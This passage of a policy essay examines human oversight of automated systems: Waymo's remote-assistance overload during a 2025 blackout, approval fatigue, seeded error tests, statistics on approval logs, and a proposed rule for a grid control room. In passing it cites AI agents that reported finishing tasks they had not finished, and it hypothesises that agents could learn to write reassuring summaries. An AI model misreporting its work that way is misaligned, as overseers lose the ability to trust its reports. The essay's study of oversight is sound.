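A surge of this kind happened on 20 December 2025, when a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm it is safe to cross. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes this help as advice that the car's software can reject. But a car that had asked for confirmation waited for an answer, so in practice the remote worker was in the loop.

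In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had little trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area, though ordinary traffic and other causes explain some of them. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself.

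In its first account of the evening, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo reported that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. It had introduced the confirmation step as a precaution in its early days and was now adapting it to a larger fleet.

By February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That can work when cars need help at different times. In a power cut, many need it at once, which breaks the queueing model's assumption that requests arrive independently. The cars also got in each other's way. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff deal with each car separately.

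*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that the city's emergency dispatchers also had to wait. They spent more than two and a half hours on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and were on hold for most of that time. A stopped Waymo delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes. The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and thinks it missed many more because its staff were busy with the emergency.

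Waymo's announced fixes mostly reduce the cars' need to ask a person. Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests, and a sudden rise in requests alerts its staff. This is sensible if the cars can cross dark junctions safely, and the 7,000 crossings are some evidence that they can. They are weaker evidence that the cars could cope with an earthquake, when roads may be blocked and phone networks may fail too.

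#### What the regulators did

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a hearing in January, Waymo declined to tell the commission how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. It disclosed the figures three weeks later but argued that the event raised no safety issue that needed new rules. San Francisco wanted companies to have emergency plans that grow with their fleets, and to test those plans in exercises with the city. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), the engineer Philip Koopman went further, saying that regulators should demand proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake.

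In April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules that require driverless car companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds. If local officials close off an emergency area, companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) doesn't present these rules as a response to the power cut. It mentions qualifications and training for remote staff, but no minimum number of them. According to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*, China long required roughly one remote operator for every three cars but has since loosened the rule.

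A response deadline is probably better than a fixed ratio of staff to cars, because a company can meet it by hiring people or by improving its cars so that they need less help. But the DMV's 30-second deadline applies to calls from first responders, and its summary sets no deadline for answering a car that is waiting at a junction. Outsiders also lack the data to calculate how many staff a company needs. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that seven companies answered a US senator's questions about remote assistance, and none disclosed how often its staff intervene.

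Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission approved a large expansion of Waymo's service in August, after asking how the company would protect riders during major disruptions. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the San Francisco power cut. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) ruled that objection out of scope because the DMV is responsible for whether the cars can operate safely on public roads.

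### Agents that take hundreds of steps

AI agents can overload a reviewer even on an ordinary day. Suppose an agent prepares a grid company's outage plan in 500 steps, such as looking up a line's limits, running a simulation or sending a contractor a message. A person who spent 30 seconds checking each step would need more than four hours.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that people who supervise AI agents stop paying attention and gradually get worse at supervising. They have to supervise the agent while doing their own work. The agent asks for permission so often that they start approving requests without reading them, which the paper calls "approval fatigue". They also fall back on shortcuts because the agent works faster than they can follow. In one study the paper cites, experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed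 that code was correct if it passed its tests.

Training could make this worse. If developers treat users' approvals as a sign of good work, and tired users approve anything easy to skim, agents may learn to write reassuring summaries.

This position paper draws on earlier research and reports no experiment of its own, and its training loop is a hypothesis. Much of its evidence about agents comes from programmers, some of it from their own accounts. It also cites early evidence that brain connectivity drops when people write essays with AI, but that is little help in judging whether an operator would spot a bad switching plan. The evidence for approval fatigue is more convincing because it fits what happens in alarm floods and, more loosely, how experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent moved away from routine approval.

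The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. It answers that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. That is a good answer for an agent that operates equipment, but an agent that only drafts a plan is closer to a search engine.

The paper's suggestion of "batch review" takes advantage of this. The agent finishes a sensible unit of work, software checks whatever needs no judgement, and a person reviews all of it. An engineer could spend half an hour reviewing the finished outage plan instead of four hours reviewing its 500 steps one by one. The agent must not do anything irreversible before that review, so the message to the contractor would have to wait.

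### Setting limits in advance

An agent that has to act within seconds can't wait for a batch review. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the person responsible for such an agent set its terms before it starts. These cover what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, what it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand over to a person. Afterwards, the responsible person inspects what the agent did and revises the terms.

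A grid company could, for instance, allow an agent to relieve overloads at twelve named substations, but never where a repair crew is working. The agent would have to avoid repeatedly disconnecting the same district, and hand control to the operator if its forecasts became unreliable or a storm approached.

The later inspection is needed because a series of reasonable actions can add up to a bad result. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that manages a professor's diary and has a good reason for each meeting it declines. Over a week, most of the people it turns away are students who need supervision, which the professor would never have accepted. Inspectors also need records from the equipment itself, because agents in tests cited by the paper reported finishing tasks they had not finished. If a company can't build an agent that follows its terms and leaves a usable record, Baum and colleagues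 say it should postpone using the agent.

### Do these methods still count as human control?

Relay settings suggest that limits set in advance can keep people in control. Engineers choose the settings, test them and change them when the grid changes, and hardly anyone thinks the engineers have lost control of the grid because nobody gives approval each time a relay trips a breaker. AI is a harder case, because a relay follows a fixed rule while a learned model may do unexpected things within its limits.

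The limits should therefore count as human control only if something other than the model enforces them and someone who understands the process can tighten them immediately. Any handover must also give the operator enough time to act, which is at least 10–15 minutes by the process industry's standard. Baum and colleagues would still expect whoever set the limits to answer for the results, even for harm that was not their fault. That person would have to explain and justify the limits, but would not automatically take the blame.

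Sampling gives people much less control. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a week, one in 1,000 is harmful, and a reviewer examines 500 at random and recognises every error. The reviewer has only a 39% chance of finding at least one of the ten or so harmful actions, and would find it after the harm was done. If one in 100 actions were harmful, the chance would be over 99%. Sampling can therefore reveal that a system has deteriorated, so that someone can stop it or change its limits, but it can't replace approval for an action that might cause a disaster the first time.

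An automatic safe state can give people the time they need to take control, though it is not itself human control. A chemical plant that shuts itself down in seconds gives its operators hours to decide how to restart it. But "safe" can be hard to define. A Waymo that stops at a junction may be safe for its passenger and still block an ambulance. A power grid cannot stop and wait, because supply has to match demand every second. If a grid company's AI reaches its limits, simpler automatic controls have to keep the grid stable until the operators can take over.

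## Can a regulator tell whether review is real?

When a grid company says that an operator reviews every switching proposal, its regulator will find the claim hard to check, because inspectors see mostly documents and a careful approval leaves the same log entry as a careless one. If regulators could tell the two apart, they could require review that catches errors, and the argument over review mandates would be much easier to settle.

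### Four conditions and how to fake them

The April 2026 version of California's SB 1011 described real review in more detail than most bills do. It set four conditions for reviewers, according to the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1011 (McNerney)* (2026). An inspector could check something about each condition, but a company could also meet each one only on paper.

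| Condition | What an inspector could check | How a company could comply on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant expertise | Whether reviewers have recently done the task by hand | Assign licensed staff who work in a different specialty |
| Enough information, time and data | Proposals per reviewer in the busiest hour; whether reviewers can rerun the calculation | Link to data that nobody has time to open |
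| Authority to reject without adverse consequences | Who must agree to a rejection; what happened to people who rejected proposals | Adopt a policy, then question every rejection at the next appraisal |
| No workflow, performance measure or pressure that makes rejection impractical | Targets, bonuses and staffing levels | Drop the written target and let managers mention it in person |

Time is the easiest of these to inspect. According to CASRA (2018), a research centre for aviation security, EU law normally lets airport staff review X-ray images of cabin baggage for no more than 20 minutes at a time, after which they must spend at least ten minutes away from the images. An inspector can check compliance from time stamps. A control room could have a similar limit, though the right interval for judging switching proposals is probably different.

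Authority is much harder to inspect. A company whose operators never reject anything has had no rejections to punish, so its record looks clean. An inspector would have to interview operators privately and ask what they expect would happen if they rejected something.

The bill would have let the state's utility regulator request any records it needed to verify compliance. But the required standards did not include a test of whether reviewers catch errors, so the regulator would have known what review each company had arranged but not whether it worked.

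### What makes an overseer effective

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer reduces risk only if they have the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the job. SB 1011's conditions cover power and knowledge well but do little to address self-control or intentions directly. A qualified operator with plenty of time may still be exhausted, or so bored that their attention drifts. They may also have a conflicting duty, such as keeping the day's maintenance on schedule when rejecting a proposal would delay it.

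Gaube and colleagues break the knowledge requirement into three parts that an inspector could examine separately. The warning signs have to reach the overseer in time, and the overseer has to notice them and interpret them correctly. Suppose an operator approves a switch that overloads a line. If the line's load was missing from the screen, the company needs better data. If the operator missed the figure among forty others, the company needs a better display. If the operator saw the figure but misinterpreted it, the company needs better training.

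Their framework also gives oversight roles to people other than the operator. Developers or managers should look for trends across many decisions, and compliance staff should enforce legal duties. Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template for companies, auditors and regulators, and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling in the template revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave a problem for the other to handle. The template is useful for finding gaps like this, but a company can complete it without knowing whether its reviewers catch anything.

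### Checklists, tests and unfinished standards

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes how auditors could verify oversight with a checklist or an experiment. A checklist might ask whether the system has a stop button and whether the overseer knows that people tend to trust AI too much. In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set time while researchers recorded which errors they detected and whether they intervened correctly.

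Checklists are cheap, but a company can pass one with overseers who catch nothing. Experiments cost more and require expertise that small companies lack, and a company might have to repeat them after every AI update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest adding an experiment when a checklist doesn't give clear results. For control rooms this seems too lenient, because a fully ticked checklist gives a clear result that may still be wrong.

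Laux and Ruschemeier note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the EU's AI Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias. This requirement invites box-ticking, because a slide presentation can make operators aware of the bias without making them any better at resisting it.

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), proposes a "forced error" mode in a non-binding guide. In this mode, the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs so that the deployer can see how its staff respond. The provider would build the mode, and the deployer would use it before release and in training. AESIA would allow it only in test environments, because a deliberate error in live operation could cause a real error.

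Technical standards may decide how much testing European companies do. If a provider follows a standard that the EU has officially adopted for the AI Act, regulators presume that the provider meets the requirements the standard covers. The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, includes clauses on reaction time, overload, testing for automation bias, and cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible, according to the contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The draft groups oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. The contents list mentions blocking unreviewed outputs only for remote biometric identification, which is consistent with Article 14, since that article does not impose a general duty to have a person approve outputs.

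Public comments on the draft closed on 7 October 2026, according to DIN, the German standards body, so the text could still change before the infrastructure rules apply in December 2027. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), a separate international document, was also a draft, with comments due by February 2026. It offers guidance to organisations of all types, so it is less useful to an inspector than a set of requirements. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that standards for the logs inspectors would need were not final in June either.

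### Seeded tests at airports

Airports have used a form of seeded testing called threat image projection for about two decades. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test, and the software records the share of added threats each screener detects.

Many countries require airports to use threat image projection. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that, under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum detection rate must take remedial training and pass a test before they return to work. In an older regulation, the European Commission called for regular reviews of the technical requirements, particularly the size of the image library. Screeners could memorise the images in a small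 library.

At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners detected 88% of the added threats on average. Real threats are so rare that it is harder to establish whether the added ones help screeners find them, but laboratory experiments suggest that they can. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the 250 ordinary displays contained a T. When the researchers added 50 displays with known targets and feedback, either scattered among the ordinary ones or grouped in the middle, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays and raised no more false alarms.

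In further experiments by the same team, the benefit seemed to come from making targets feel more common rather than from feedback alone. It also depended on how closely the added targets resembled the real ones, so if a company tested its control-room operators only with obvious overloads, they might get no better at noticing a proposal based on a false sensor reading.

Other studies are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier research that tried seven ways to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, but they also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan. Seeded tests are therefore better established as a way to measure reviewers' performance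 than to improve it.

Test images measure performance well only if they are realistic, because a screener who learns to spot fakes will score well without getting better at finding guns. In the airport study, screeners rated 34% of the test images as having visible flaws or showing an implausible situation, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images of loose items in trays but 8% of images of bags.

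Undercover tests can produce very different results. *Individual differences* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners. That figure comes from 2015 tests in which US government agents tried to carry mock weapons and explosives through airport checkpoints. The tests covered the whole checkpoint, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 88% detection rate, but it is still a good reason for a regulator to run some tests that neither staff nor their managers expect.

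A control room can't copy the airport method exactly. If an operator approved a seeded switching proposal, a real breaker would open unless the software blocked the command. Even an operator who correctly rejected the proposal might neglect a real problem while reviewing it. Seeded proposals that look urgent are therefore better tested in simulators. A company could safely plant errors in the next day's switching plan, since it would have hours to remove any that the reviewer missed.

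### How many tests are enough

Suppose operators catch 45 of 50 seeded errors. The observed catch rate is 90%, but another 50 tests might easily give a different figure. A common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. If *n* is the number of tests and *p* the share caught, the interval is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 50, this gives 0.871 ± 0.085, or about 79% to 96%.

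| Seeded errors caught | 95% interval for the true catch rate |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 60–98% |
| 45 of 50 | 79–96% |
| 180 of 200 | 85–93% |
| 450 of 500 | 87–92% |

A regulator that requires an 80% catch rate must decide whether an inconclusive result counts as a pass. With 50 tests, the whole interval lies above 80% if operators catch at least 46 errors, and below 80% if they catch 34 or fewer. Anything from 35 to 45 is inconclusive. If the regulator passes only teams whose whole interval lies above 80%, a team that really catches 90% of errors would pass only 43% of the time with 50 tests, but about 97% of the time with 200.

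These figures describe the team as a whole. If ten operators share 50 tests, each gets five. An operator who catches four of the five could have a true catch rate anywhere from 38% to 96%, a range far too wide to justify disciplining anyone.

The test must also include correct proposals, to measure how often operators wrongly refuse them. If they wrongly refuse 4 of 200, the confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.8% to 5%. By the earlier calculation for an AI that errs once in a thousand proposals, even 5% would be acceptable if a missed error does 100 times as much harm as a wrong refusal.

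The catch rate measured in a simulator is likely to be higher than the rate on an ordinary night shift, and more tests would not remove this bias. Operators know that they are in a simulator. Any practical test also has to make errors more common than they really are, and people miss rare errors more often. If one real proposal in 1,000 is harmful, a test that included 50 harmful ones at that rate would need 50,000 proposals, which would take more than 8,000 hours at six an hour.

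### What approval logs reveal

Logs cover the ordinary night shift, but the most obvious figure in them, the override rate, is ambiguous. In these three invented control rooms, operators override 10 of 10,000 proposals:

| | Errors the AI makes | Errors operators catch | Good proposals they reject | Errors they miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | 10 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Room B | 100 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
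| Room C | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

In each of Rooms A, B and C, operators override 0.1% of the AI's proposals. Room A has a good AI and alert operators. Room B's operators miss nine errors in ten, and Room C's operators reject only good proposals. A regulator therefore can't tell from the override rate alone whether review is real. Setting a minimum rate would make matters worse, because operators could meet it by rejecting proposals at random.

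To tell control rooms where review is real from those where it isn't, someone has to work out afterwards which proposals were wrong. AESIA recommends recording both what the system proposed and what the person did. A grid company could also save the state of the network at the time of each proposal, so independent software could later recalculate the effect of every proposal, including the rejected ones. The software would still miss errors caused by false data, because it would use the same readings as the original system.

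A regulator can use review times to catch careless approval, but not to confirm that a review was careful. An operator who approves twenty complicated proposals in a minute has not read them, but one who takes three minutes over each may have been doing something else. Requiring a minimum time probably wouldn't help much, because in earlier research that Becker and colleagues cite, people still missed rare targets when they had to wait before answering.

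Some patterns in reviewers' behaviour are more informative than averages. Careful reviewers would normally spend longer on difficult proposals and open the supporting data more often when something looks odd. If review times are the same for a routine switch and for one that affects half a city, or fall sharply when the queue grows, an inspector should ask why. If the recalculation finds many more errors after an AI update but operators reject no more proposals than before, they have probably stopped checking.

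Record-keeping can discourage rejection. Sterz and colleagues warn that overseers who must file a report after every override may decide not to override when they can't easily explain their doubts. A fairer rule would require equal effort for either decision, such as one short reason for each approval or rejection. Companies should also keep these records out of individual performance appraisals, or the records will create the pressure that SB 1011 tried to prohibit.

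### Practising without the AI

Seeded tests and logs show whether operators can supervise the AI while it runs. Operators need separate practice to take over manually if it fails, a problem airlines have already faced with automated flight. In January 2013, after flight data showed an increase in manual handling errors, the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allowed. The alert was only advice, but a rule adopted later that year made some manual practice in simulators compulsory, including flying with unreliable speed readings.

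A grid company could run two kinds of drill. In the simpler one, the company switches off the AI at an announced time, and the crew runs a simulated grid for a shift with ordinary tools. In the harder one, the AI keeps running but starts giving plausible but wrong advice, and the crew has to realise it should take over. Inspectors could record how long the crew took to notice, how long the handover took, and whether the grid stayed within its limits.

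A yearly drill, like the one in the clause Montana's legislators deleted, may give operators much less practice than expected. If a control room has five crews and only one takes part each year, each crew practises once every five years. A company could also schedule the drill for a quiet weekday with extra engineers present, or switch off the AI but keep using a forecasting program that depends on the same model. The rule should therefore list the software that must be off and require every crew to take part with normal staffing.

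Nobody knows precisely how much practice operators need to maintain these skills. A regulator could begin with two drills a year for each crew and schedule them more often if performance falls between drills. Some of the practice should happen on the live grid, since operators who have only used a simulator may hesitate with real equipment. Doing this during quiet periods, with the AI on standby, would limit the risk.

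### Loosening review in stages

Approval of every proposal may be sensible for a new system and wasteful for one with a long record. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), describes how oversight loosens:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription.
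2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews decisions after the fact.
3. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The AI may choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which limits the harm an error could do.

By the rule of three, 100 prescriptions without a serious error would mean, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 3%. After 500, the limit falls to 0.6%. Both limits assume that physicians notice every error. If they catch only 60% of errors, a clean record for the first 100 patients is consistent with a true error rate of up to 5%.

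A 3% error rate may be tolerable for acne creams but would be alarming for circuit breakers. However, a grid assistant could build up evidence much faster. At 144 routine proposals a day, it would make 3,000 in three weeks. If independent recalculation found none of them dangerous, the rate of dangerous proposals would be below about one in 1,000.

Decisions about emergency load shedding might come up only a few times a year, so comparable evidence about them would take centuries to collect. A good record on routine switching is weak evidence about them. A regulator should therefore loosen review separately for each type of action, and only when the results justify it, not merely after a set number of cases. It should also restore full review after a major update.

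### A rule for the grid control room

The rule below combines these tools for a transmission company with 20 operators and an AI switching assistant. Its thresholds are illustrative, except those taken from existing industrial practice.

| Action | Who reviews it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting customers | A certified operator decides; the AI may only recommend | Before the action |
| Switching that could cause a wider outage | A certified operator approves it after an independent simulation | Before the action |
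| Routine switching that is quick to reverse | A certified operator at first; later, software checks every action and an engineer checks a sample | Before the action at first, later afterwards |
| Adjustments needed within seconds | An engineer sets limits that separate software enforces | Limits beforehand, records weekly |
| Tomorrow's switching plan | An engineer reviews the finished plan | Before it takes effect |

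Relays that already disconnect customers automatically would stay as they are. The company could count an operator's approval as a safeguard only if the operator had at least 15 minutes to decide. Otherwise, it would need another form of protection. Each operator would handle no more than one approval every ten minutes on average, the rate the process industries recommend for alarms. When more proposals arrived than operators could review, the extra ones would lapse, and simpler automatic controls would keep the grid stable.

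Routine switching would move from individual approval to later review once independent recalculation had found nothing dangerous in 3,000 consecutive proposals. One dangerous proposal or a major update would return it to individual approval.

Every six months, and before any major update goes live, an independent tester would give the operators 1,000 proposals in a simulator, 50 of them harmful. At three minutes each, this would take 50 hours in total, or two and a half hours for each of 20 operators. The regulator would keep the test proposals secret, draw some from near misses at other companies, and replace them regularly. To pass, operators would have to catch at least 46 of the 50 harmful proposals and wrongly refuse no more than 5% of the good ones. If a company wanted to claim that review misses no more than one harmful proposal in ten, its operators would have to catch all 50, because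 only then would the whole confidence interval for their catch rate lie above 90%.

Twice a year, every crew would also run the simulated grid for a full shift without the AI. Smaller companies could share a simulator and a tester.

If the operators caught only 35 to 45 of the 50 harmful proposals, they would fail the test. The company could keep using the assistant, but a second operator would have to check separately every proposal that needs approval. This would be a temporary measure because research on such double checks is mixed. Within two months, the operators would be tested on another 50 harmful proposals and would need to catch at least 88 of the 100 in total.

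If operators caught 34 or fewer errors, or failed the second round, the company would have 24 hours to stop the assistant from proposing any action that needs approval. Operators would go back to their previous tools for that work. Before restoring the function, the company would have to find out whether the screen, the workload or the training was at fault, fix the problem and pass a new test. If operators caught enough errors but refused too many good proposals, the company would have two months to correct that before facing the same restriction. In each case the company would bear the consequences, and an individual operator's results would lead only to more training.

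If a crew fails the manual drill, the regulator can't simply order the company to switch off the AI, because the crew has just shown that it can't run the grid without it. Perversely, this makes the company harder to penalise as its operators' skills decline. The rule would therefore require every crew to pass the drill before the AI first goes live. If a crew failed later, the company would have to add someone who had passed to each of that crew's shifts and could not give the AI any new functions until the whole crew passed again.
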